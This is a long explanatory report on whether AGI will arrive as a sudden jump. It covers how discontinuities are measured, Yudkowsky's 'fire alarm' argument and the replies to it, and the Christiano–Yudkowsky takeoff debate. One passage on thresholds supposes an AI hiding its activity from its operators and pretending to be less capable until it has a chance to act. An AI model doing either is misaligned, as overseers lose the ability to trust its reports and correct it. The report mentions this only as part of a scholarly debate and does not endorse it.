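# Will AGI Arrive as a Sudden Surprise? The Evidence on Jumps in Progress and on What Insiders and Outsiders Can See

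## What counts as a sudden breakthrough, and sudden to whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and researchers have argued for decades about how it will arrive. Some expect a long series of systems, each a little better than the last. Others expect AI to stay well short of human ability until somebody finds a missing idea, and then to catch up quickly. Some also claim that a successful AGI project would look far from success, or even impossible, to everyone outside it until it was finished. The best-known statement of this claim is a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

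That claim combines two questions. The first is whether progress itself jumps, and the second is whether progress that looks smooth to the people making it can still surprise everyone else. If the answer to either is yes, AGI would be sudden for most of the world. But past inventions are evidence mainly about the first question, and past forecasts mainly about the second. A government that wanted more warning would also have to act differently depending on which answer was yes.

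### AGI, and the trouble with dating it

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it would be reasonable to call it the first model of the "AGI era". Brockman had once predicted that AGI would come in one big moment, but he now says it has come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

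There are many definitions of AGI. OpenAI used to define it as an automated system that can perform all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for it with the test batteries psychologists use on people, scored from 0% to 100%. The AI systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of that bar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, describes these systems' abilities as jagged, meaning strong on tasks that depend on knowledge but badly deficient in storing long-term memories.

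At the other end, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers the first large language models already general, though barely articulate, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman at arithmetic and still be narrow.

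So well-informed people can date AGI to 2023 or earlier, to September 2026 or to some future year, even if they agree about what each model can do. The definition used here (nearly all intellectual work, at least as well as people) requires both breadth and a level of skill. It still sets a threshold on abilities that come in degrees, and even smooth progress crosses a threshold on a particular day. An abrupt-sounding announcement that AGI has arrived is therefore not evidence of a jump.

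### Measuring a jump

Identifying a jump in progress requires a measure of progress and some idea of what would have happened anyway. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, developed a method for this while searching the history of technology for jumps, and found that they were rare. This report uses the group's definition of a discontinuity as a single advance far above the past trend. Its size is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

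AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* contains a small worked example. Five years ago some measure stood at 600, and it had been rising by 2 a year, so the value to expect today is 610. A new development takes it to 800 instead. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old pace. Five years really did pass, and those come off:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

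AI Impacts calls discontinuities of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred years "large", so this one falls just short of "large".

Because the calculation subtracts the time that passed, catching up does not count. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of anything new. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of such scooters in the world goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but uninteresting. The number of AGI systems will also go from zero to one at some point. The interesting question is whether some broader measure that was already rising, such as the share of research work that AI can do, jumps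 on the same day.

Choosing the trend takes the most judgement. Suppose the measure in the example had been growing exponentially, by a third of one percent a year, which at 600 is the same 2 points. It would then have needed about 86 years to reach 800, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 81. AI Impacts' researchers lean towards exponential curves in doubtful cases. After two unusually fast points in a row, they accept the faster pace as the new trend. They reserve the label "robust" for points that clearly depart from a well-established trend. Yudkowsky has objected that people can always find a smooth curve in hindsight, which doesn't help them forecast. AI Impacts partly meets this objection by fitting the trend only to earlier points, but the researcher who picks the curve still knows what happened next.

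The size of a year of progress also depends on how fast the field is moving. For a quantity that has been doubling every year, a ten-year discontinuity is a single advance to about a thousand times the trend value. In a fast-moving field, an advance can change what users can do and still count as only a year or two of progress. AI Impacts illustrates its definition with the playing strength of chess programs, which in 2007 rose by a bit over five years' worth at once. That step is visible on a graph but falls short of the ten-year mark.

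Continuous progress, then, is progress without discontinuities. The word does not have its mathematical meaning. As Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in an online wiki, puts it, one could model even the most abrupt takeoff as a continuous function. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

### Fast, soon and surprising

Speed is what people most often confuse with a discontinuity. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each round of improvement may come sooner than the last, and progress may become very steep. AI Impacts does not strictly count this as a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, but it concedes that the result could look much like one to the people living through it. Calling the smooth scenario "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. The LessWrong post *slow takeoff is a terrible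 term for maybe even faster* argues that smooth progress may well reach the end point at an earlier date, because AI contributes to AI research all along the way, whereas in the abrupt scenario nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end.

How soon AGI arrives is a separate question from whether it arrives suddenly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and at 2028 or 2029 by October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. These shortening estimates don't imply a jump, since someone can forecast AGI in two years by extending a smooth trend. AGI could also be fifty years away and still arrive in a leap after forty-nine years of stagnation.

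Surprise is a gap between what happened and what a given group had forecast, so the word means little unless one says whose forecast. The two groups that matter here are insiders, who see the leading project's unpublished results, and outsiders, who do not. Outsiders include experts such as senior researchers at rival laboratories, however well they would understand the results if they saw them.

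In the same weeks as the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society relays, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check it. So while outsiders debated whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI insiders already had a stronger model.

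Smooth progress can surprise outsiders when a laboratory keeps its intermediate results to itself. Take the numbers 600 and 800 again, and suppose they are test scores five years apart. Inside the laboratory, the score rises by 6 points in the first year and then by 13, 26, 52 and 103. Judged by the pace of the year before, the first year brings three years' worth of progress and each later year about two, so no single year holds a discontinuity of more than two years. The staff see a steep, accelerating climb without a break. Outsiders know only the old score of 600 and the old pace of 2 points a year, so they forecast 610. When the laboratory publishes the 800, it is 190 points above their forecast, which makes it a jump of 95 years in the public record.

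Both descriptions are correct because what the laboratory could do and what the public knew are different series. AI Impacts touches on this when it says that a complete definition of a metric would have to specify how the information reaches the observer.

Secrecy alone would not have surprised outsiders. If the yearly gains had been doubling for a decade before the laboratory stopped publishing, an outsider could have extended the curve and come close to 800. Outsiders were surprised because the pace changed and they saw no sign of it.

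People can also see some jumps coming. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* credits the steamship Great Eastern with a discontinuity of around 400 years in ship size. Yet shipbuilders worked on the vessel beside the Thames for almost four years before its launch in 1858. Anyone who had seen the plans or walked past the hull would have known that such a large ship was coming, even though the trend in earlier ships put it centuries away. Large projects often give this kind of notice, so it is worth asking of any AI project whether outsiders could see signs of it before it is finished.

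### A jump to AGI and a jump from it

People who argue over a "hard takeoff" often have different events in mind. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished "sudden emergence" from an "explosive aftermath". Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes the first as the hypothesis that AI development produces mostly inconsequential systems and then jumps to extremely capable ones, which would be a discontinuity *to* AGI. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes the second as a discontinuity *from* AGI, in which AI improves extremely rapidly once the first highly capable system exists, until it reaches superintelligence, a level far above any human.

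Neither hypothesis implies the other. AI might approach human ability over many years, visibly and with large effects on the economy, and then improve very rapidly once it could do all of its own research. Or a single missing idea might turn poor systems into human-level ones within weeks, but further gains might then be slow because they required building more computers.

Separating sudden emergence from an explosive aftermath also shows what a given argument can support. The claim that AI will improve itself mainly supports an explosive aftermath. It supports sudden emergence only if the ability to do useful AI research also arrives all at once rather than by degrees. Brockman's remark about bits and pieces is some evidence against sudden emergence, at least for AGI as Brockman understands it, but it doesn't settle whether the aftermath would be explosive. This report is mainly about sudden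 emergence, and it discusses the aftermath where an argument about it also bears on how AGI arrives.

### What hangs on the answer

The most obvious reason the distinction matters is that a sudden takeoff would give little warning. In a gradual takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, there would be time to test AI systems slightly below human level and involve governments, and nobody would have to get everything right in advance. But, as usual, many actors would be competing and none would be able to direct the overall course of events.

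According to AI Impacts, a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, arguably requires a large discontinuity. This is open to dispute, because a steep enough curve can turn a modest lead in time into a wide lead in ability without any jump. In the invented example above, a competitor exactly one year behind the laboratory would stand at 697 when the laboratory reached 800, a gap larger than the laboratory's total gain in its first four years.

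The two kinds of suddenness differ most in when preparation has to happen. If progress jumps, even insiders cannot predict it from the trend, so any useful preparation has to happen before there is evidence that it is needed. If progress is smooth and public, governments can reasonably delay some measures until the signs appear. If it is smooth but hidden, only a few hundred people can see the signs. Requiring laboratories to report their internal results would then give everyone else more time to prepare, but no reporting rule could do that if progress jumped.

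## The argument that outsiders will not see AGI coming

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) responds to a proposal he often encountered, that since AGI is far away, people should put off working on its dangers until some event shows that it is getting close. Yudkowsky replies that no such event will come. His first argument, about knowledge, is that people outside the leading project cannot tell whether AGI is two years away or fifty. His second, about behaviour, is that people will not agree on what any sign means, so they will be too embarrassed to act on it. Either argument could be true without the other, since people might fail to act even if a laboratory published everything, or might be ready to act but see no sign that AGI is close.

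### Why "decades away" is weak evidence

Yudkowsky thinks that when experts say a technology is fifty years off, they are mostly reporting that they don't see how to do it. People don't see how fifty years before a success, and often they still don't two years before. He cites gloomy remarks that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi made about flight and nuclear energy two or three years before achieving them. Some fifty-year forecasts do come true, but if experts make the same forecast in both cases, a listener cannot use it to tell whether the technology is fifty years away or two.

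He then argues that a technology arrives when the best-informed people in the field know enough to build it, however little the average expert knows. An expert's own inability to build AGI is therefore poor evidence about when it will arrive, unless that expert works on the leading project. To correct for this, experts would have to allow for ideas they have never heard of, and Yudkowsky sees little sign that they do. To be sure that AGI is decades away, they would also have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find, and he doubts that anyone will know that until nearly all of them have been found.

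Experts also judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work is with present tools. Engineers at the frontier always find their work hard, because they aren't paid to do what has become easy, so anyone who waits for the work to feel easy before expecting AGI will wait too long. Tools also improve, so estimates of how long AGI would take with this year's tools will tend to be too long. Yudkowsky once asked on Twitter how old an achievement with neural networks has to be before one computer science graduate can reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years, though this is a rough guess because he didn't know the respondents' credentials.

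His last premise is that most of the dates people confidently give for AGI are not based on any model of progress. He cites a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave answers decades apart to two wordings of nearly the same question.

### A question about the next two years

At a conference, a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two other famous researchers kept quiet. During the question period, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years.

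Nobody spoke at first, but eventually two panellists offered tentative replies. One suggestion was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" is. Programs were scoring between 50% and 60%, and guessing gets about half right. The panellist who suggested the schemas felt quite confident that no technique would bring programs to 80% or 90% within two years.

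A few months later there was a large advance on the test. Yudkowsky could not find the result he remembered, but somebody found a paper, submitted at most 44 days after the conference, with scores of up to 70%. When he wrote, the forecast had about a year left and had not been proven wrong.

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the panel's silence. He argues that researchers who can rule out AGI for the next ten years should also be able to rule out much smaller advances for the next two, and should have a list of them ready. Because the panel had no such list, he concludes that its members lacked a model of AI progress.

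It is a good question, but that conclusion goes too far. Yudkowsky asked for the exact limit of what is possible, and it is easier to rule out something far beyond a limit than to say where the limit lies. For example, one can be sure that nobody will run a two-minute mile without knowing what the record will be in two years. The panellists also had a practical reason to hesitate, since Demis Hassabis was present and DeepMind might have gone on to do whatever they named. The story does suggest that researchers who sounded sure when talking about decades became much less sure when asked for a claim that events could soon refute. However, it is only one anecdote, and it comes from Yudkowsky himself.

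### Two small models

A forecast can be badly wrong just before the event even if the forecaster made no mistake. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, illustrated this in the comments beneath the essay with the example of someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 appears. Each roll has a one in twenty chance of success, so the expected wait is 20 rolls. Earlier rolls don't affect later ones, so the expected wait is still 20 rolls after fifty failures, and even immediately before the roll that succeeds. The person rolling knows in advance that the last forecast will be far too long, but has no way to improve it.

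A long expected wait does not make an early success very unlikely, however. The chance of at least one 1 in the next *n* rolls is

1 − (19/20)ⁿ

which comes to about 10% for two rolls and 23% for five, and passes 50% at the fourteenth. If each roll stands for a year, somebody who says "twenty years" should also say "one chance in ten within two years". For anyone deciding whether to prepare, the second statement matters more, and experts who give a single date leave it out.

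Another commenter objected that people can study AI and learn how far along it is, which nobody can do with a die. The objection holds wherever there is partial progress to study. The die analogy fits a field where success depends on one missing idea, because insiders there are as surprised as everyone else when someone finds it.

The premise about the best knowledge in a field needs a different model. Suppose a project requires five steps, which take two years each on average. The project has finished four steps but published only two. Insiders expect it to be done in two years, while outsiders who count publications see three steps remaining and expect it to take six. The gap is wider in probabilities. If a step has the same chance of being finished each day, however long it has already taken, insiders should give a 63% chance of success within two years and outsiders should give 8%. Both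 groups reason correctly from what they know, and the underlying rate of progress never changes.

The outsiders' error equals the number of hidden steps times the average length of a step. If the laboratory keeps hiding two steps, outsiders in this example will still expect four more years of work on the day it succeeds. If they know that it usually hides two steps, they can subtract the four years and agree with the insiders. They go wrong if they don't know about the delay or don't notice that the laboratory has become more secretive.

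This model makes forecasting easier by assuming everyone knows there are five steps. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows the number, and that after each breakthrough it will be just as hard to guess how many more are needed. If he is right, insiders are partly in the position of the person with the die. He therefore says that confident forecasts of timing are rarely possible for anyone more than a year or two ahead.

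### What outsiders can infer from seeing nothing

The five-step project surprises outsiders without any jump, so even someone who expects perfectly smooth progress can accept Yudkowsky's argument about knowledge.

The argument also gives no reason to think that AGI is near. If outsiders would see the same thing whether AGI was two years away or fifty, seeing it should not change their estimate. Yudkowsky accepts this, and remarks that people were already saying "fifty years" sixty years ago. He is arguing against confidence that AGI is far off, but the argument applies equally to an outsider who is confident, on the same sort of impressions, that it is close. His case for starting work early does not depend on a short timetable either. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking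 about it today.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that outsiders would see the same thing whether or not AGI was near. Sarah Constantin, who was then working on applications of machine learning, objected in the comments that the argument was "technically true" but not probabilistic enough. A secret project far ahead of the public state of the art is always possible, but seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that none exists.

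How weak depends on how well a project can hide. Take an outsider who gives a 20% chance that some laboratory is within two years of AGI. Suppose that such a laboratory would by now have given itself away with probability one half, by publishing, leaking or releasing a product, and that a world without one produces no false signs. If the outsider sees nothing, Bayes' rule reduces the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

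If there was a 90% chance that the laboratory would have given itself away, the estimate falls to about 2%. It stays at 20% only if the laboratory could hide perfectly. Yudkowsky gave a significant probability to a hidden effort like the Manhattan Project, with little for outsiders to see until the end. A company that earns its money by selling its models fits that description less well. OpenAI, for example, chose to disclose its stronger internal model within weeks of releasing Astra.

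Constantin also found that new papers from the top conferences disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. She thought this would be odd if secret research were far ahead of published research, unless researchers were more strategic about what they released than people usually are. This is a reasonable check for hidden progress, but it relies on one reader's reactions and would be unlikely to detect a single project that had stopped publishing.

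She did have a rough model of progress, in which performance on individual benchmarks rose in proportion to computing power, one domain at a time, with little transfer between problems. She was confident that nobody would build "strong AI" within five to ten years using only concepts already in print in 2017. Nine years later, whether she was right depends on how one defines AGI and what counts as a new concept. She partly conceded Yudkowsky's last premise, saying that her answers had contradicted each other when people pressed her for dates. She also said that she didn't really disagree with the claim that there would be no fire alarm.

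### Smoke, alarms and embarrassment

That claim is part of Yudkowsky's argument about behaviour, which starts from a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each behaved as they did alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did so in only three groups out of eight. When one student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it. The presence of other people therefore greatly reduced reporting.

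Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. He suggests that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everybody knows that there may be a fire, and everybody knows that everybody knows, so nobody loses face by walking out. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people respond to it because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

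Yudkowsky expects the signs of approaching AGI to be ambiguous. When a machine does something impressive, observers learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than they had thought. He thinks that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, they learned mostly about chess. He read more into the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go, because its methods were more general, but he admits that nobody could know how many years' warning they gave. He expects that people will always be able to dispute such signs, so none will lead everyone to act together.

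Yudkowsky expected the psychology to replicate, and broadly it has. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results covering more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others makes individuals less likely to help in an emergency, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the effect was smaller when people perceived the situation as dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, as reported by the British Psychological Society, a skinny man turned violent towards a woman, and 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, against 6% of those in company. When the man was large and brutish, 44% of those alone helped, against 40% of those in company. Most of this research concerns helping a stranger rather than escaping a danger to oneself, so it bears on the smoke experiment only indirectly. It does suggest that groups fail to act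 mainly while a threat is ambiguous. If so, clearer signs of danger from AI would make people more likely to act even without an alarm.

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* reports a closer test, which used an actual alarm. Researchers at Brown University gave 150 people a dull matching task, half of them in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, and set off the fire alarm after ten minutes. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 walked to the exit, compared with 9 of the 50 beside a companion who ignored the alarm and 38 of the 50 beside one who left. The results plainly show the social effect that Latané and Darley found. But the alarm did not do what Yudkowsky says alarms do, because people still watched each other, and a companion who left had more effect on them than the siren.

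### Does anyone need an alarm?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, a long reply built on this observation, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) agrees that fear of looking foolish probably makes people too slow to respond to risks, though she is not certain that the groups are wrong and the nervous individuals right. She disputes the idea that people cannot act until an alarm goes off. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment, filmed but never written up by the psychologists, in which people sitting with actors stayed put while an alarm rang. When alarms do empty a building, she thinks it is often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, or are backed by an authority who will be annoyed if people stay.

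In her account, concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and somebody goes to look. Each person who takes the worry seriously makes it less embarrassing for the next. One of her examples is the hole in the ozone layer. Smaller groups had already become worried and investigated the problem before an American scientific report in 1976 seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Another is the meeting at Asilomar, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them had raised concerns. Other scientists opposed them to the end. She knows of no single moment in either case that convinced everybody.

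Grace therefore rejects the argument that, because there will be no alarm, the evidence will always look as it does now and people should act immediately. She expects the evidence to keep changing until AGI arrives, and advises people to read it while correcting for their own wish to look calm. She also points out that people build fire alarms, and could build one for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance, getting respected institutions to endorse them, and agreeing what to do when a system crosses one. People who write such a policy years ahead don't look frightened, and those who later act on it can say they are only following the policy.

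A reader commenting on the *Beyond fire alarms* post on the forum LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky could agree that alarms are rare everywhere, and that their rarity might simply be bad news. People would then need to coordinate in time without an alarm, and Grace's cases of this are encouraging but few. In all of them, scientists could investigate the danger openly, a feature she does not dwell on. Concern cannot build gradually around results that a laboratory keeps secret, so her reply is much stronger against Yudkowsky's argument about behaviour than against his argument about knowledge.

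### The prediction in late 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that no unmistakable sign, recognised by everyone, would appear before an AGI was running, and so far he has been right. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) found that rapid gains in AI had produced deeply divided factions instead of a shared view of the danger. Even the claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived set off a dispute but no alarm, which is more disagreement than Yudkowsky's prediction required. Two months later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign.

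However, the prediction was easy to get right. It holds as long as one sizeable group disagrees, and Grace could find no danger, from climate change to covid, on which everyone had come to agree. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether people are paralysed.

Yudkowsky's more specific expectations are a better test, and they have held up less well. He thought respectable people would not even say that AGI might be ten years off until the signs were blatant, and that the heads of major AI research groups would still be publishing articles against worrying when only the last piece was missing. By October 2026, Hassabis and Brockman were publicly treating AGI as close or already here. Yudkowsky did allow for blatant signs very shortly before the end, so his defenders can say that the end is now close. Grace's readers can say that concern has built up gradually, as she described.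 The public statements fit both readings. But unless the end is very near, they fit badly with his expectation that outsiders' knowledge would stay roughly the same until then, because Hassabis, who sees unpublished results, publicly shortened his estimate twice in under a year.

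## Theoretical reasons to expect a jump, and the replies

Most technologies improve without large jumps, so anyone who expects AI to jump needs a reason to think AI is different. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced a list of such reasons. She was disappointed that the debate had changed so few minds, and hoped that writing down arguments people mostly made in private would help. She found none of them very compelling, but supposed she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject expected a sudden takeoff.

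AI Impacts' online catalogue has eleven entries, each giving an argument, the replies to it, and what would change the researchers' minds. Several are variants of one another. The ones people still debate are about evolution, thresholds, a simple algorithm that nobody has found yet, and AI that improves AI.

### From apes to humans

Human evolution gives one reason to worry that developers might enlarge their models many times with modest results, and then get something radically more capable from one more enlargement of the usual size. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. That increase was also quick, taking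 about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. That last comparison is forced, as its author admits, but the worry is reasonable.

AI Impacts replies that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction rather than skill at physics. Measured by survival and reproduction, humans may not be much further above earlier hominids than those hominids were above other animals. Human success may also owe more to language, and to what groups can do with it, than to better individual brains.

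Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of gradual progress, gives a similar answer. If nothing has been improving an ability, the easy gains remain, and a small change can improve it enormously. AI companies badly want their systems to be good at intellectual work, so he expects them to take the easy gains as they find them.

Yudkowsky answered that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also do nuclear engineering. He concluded that some small changes in design must bring ability in many fields at once, and that AI researchers might come across one. He accepts that the curve of progress should look different when people are deliberately looking for generality. The evolutionary case shows that such designs exist, but it is much weaker evidence that one would arrive without warning in an industry that constantly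 tests its products for these same abilities.

### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

Christiano set out his general case for continuity in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make it first. So before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there should be one that is merely very intelligent, and it would already be transforming the economy and earning its owners enormous sums before its successor arrived.

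Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and to spend heavily on it, so a cheap change that made AI ten times as useful would soon be found. He also thinks that few inventions have depended on one secret ingredient, and that past advances in AI have depended on such ingredients relatively little.

To make the view testable, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. He gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

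If he is right, outsiders should get a warning too, because the slightly worse versions will be products people can buy. But this depends on many competitors, a worse version worth nearly as much, and some way to sell it.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated on a chat server in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that slightly worse versions nearly always exist but often don't matter. A nuclear reactor an hour short of working produces no useful power. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas might have far less than 95% of the final system's ability. He complained that Christiano's essay treats smooth progress as the default and then finds a reason to set aside each exception.

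Bitcoin is a weaker example than it looks, because Christiano's argument is about fields where many people are working on the same problem, and few people were trying to invent Bitcoin. Yudkowsky's better examples are AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which surprised specialists even though they already knew its predecessor. These examples suggest that one well-organised laboratory can get far ahead of the rest of its field, at least on a single task.

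### Thresholds and cheap copies

Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects could be sudden. Boats, for example, may improve gradually until one day they can reach the next island. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200, which also takes a year, changes all of society.

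AI Impacts replies with an example in which a gun firing at just over 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers whose guns reach 100 metres a second will then put in effort until the better gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The speed of guns may jump, but value for money hardly changes. The researchers admit that this argument is theoretical and that they don't know how well the evidence supports it.

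The reply works for thresholds that people can see and profit from crossing. Yudkowsky also worries about a threshold that nobody is trying to reach. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. No company is investing in a gradual approach to that point, so competition will not make the change less sudden. An AI waiting for its chance might also pretend to be less capable than it is, and then insiders would be as surprised as everyone else.

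Human ability could be a threshold, since a machine slightly worse than a worker may be worth little and a slightly better one may take the job. AI Impacts answers that workers differ in skill, and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. By the time a machine can replace a person entirely, it should be far better than people at parts of the work. But people usually start using machines for those parts much earlier, as drivers do with navigation. They can't use every advantage of a machine this way, since a human driver can't gain a computer's speed.

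Another argument for a jump is that software is easy to copy, so once a laboratory has one AGI it can run a great many, and the world's total intelligence would leap. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts think this argument rests on a confusion. Nearly all software is easy to copy, but new programs seldom cause leaps because they replace slightly worse programs that are already running on many machines. A new audio player, for instance, replaces an older one.

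Suppose a company has enough hardware to run a million copies of its best model. If a new model does 10% more work than the old one, the company's total output rises by 10%. If the new model does fifty times as much, the total rises fiftyfold, but so does the output of a single copy. Copying cannot create a jump, because it multiplies the old and new output by the same million, though it can make an existing jump matter far more to the world.

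This assumes that the company could use a million copies of the old model. If people had to check everything the old model did, a shortage of checkers might have limited the company to ten thousand copies. A slightly better model that needed no checking could then expand to a million, and the total would jump about a hundredfold although each copy was only a little better. The example of the guns still gives some reassurance, because companies would pay well for models that needed less checking, and the need for checking would probably shrink gradually.

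### What would tell the two views apart

Christiano's test on world output is clear, but its result may come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its trend until AI destroys the world. He thinks regulation will hold back useful systems, and has seriously suggested that the world might end before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Ordinary economic growth in 2026 therefore fits both views. A four-year doubling of output would count heavily against Yudkowsky. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would refute Christiano, but in Yudkowsky's scenario no one would survive to observe the result.

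AI's contribution to AI research provides earlier evidence. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be only a month, or an hour, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average but keeps growing if each causes 1.001.

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is a good one, but growth just above the threshold is slow. With a multiplication factor of 1.001, a reaction takes almost 700 generations to double. Each generation in a reactor lasts well under a second, so the delay hardly matters. If a generation of AI models takes two months, 700 generations take more than a century. A quick takeoff would need either a factor well above one or much shorter generations, and insiders would have a fair chance of noticing either.

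AI has now reached a stage of mediocre self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe signs over the past year that AI is speeding up AI research, though they estimate that the effect is too weak to sustain itself. Christiano expected a stage like this. It counts against the idea that useful self-improvement will appear only days before the end, but it is less of a problem for someone who thinks today's systems are the wrong kind of AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave different odds on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which provided a much earlier test of their disagreement.

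### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

If a technology is both simple and valuable, researchers may need only a few steps to find it, and each step may bring a huge gain. AI Impacts considers whether intelligence is like this, and replies that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most detailed recent case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that a new method could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent almost at once.

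Byrnes thinks that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, will never become AGI. His standard for AGI is demanding and includes founding a company and building it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence that another method exists. The cortex has roughly 100 million repeating units and learns vision, language and science, though nobody knows how. The plan for the whole brain also fits in a rather small genome, so he infers that the algorithm is fairly simple.

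He expects this method to need little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of what developers were using to train LLMs in 2022.

Byrnes also expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive until very late. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting such a system to do anything useful that LLMs cannot. After that, he guesses, superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time, and possibly only a single training run. The developers might not release the weaker versions, because the work would cost so little that they wouldn't need the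 revenue.

In this scenario, progress jumps and outsiders are surprised, even without self-improvement or secrecy. The early papers could all be public, but outsiders would ignore them because they looked like any other obscure line of research.

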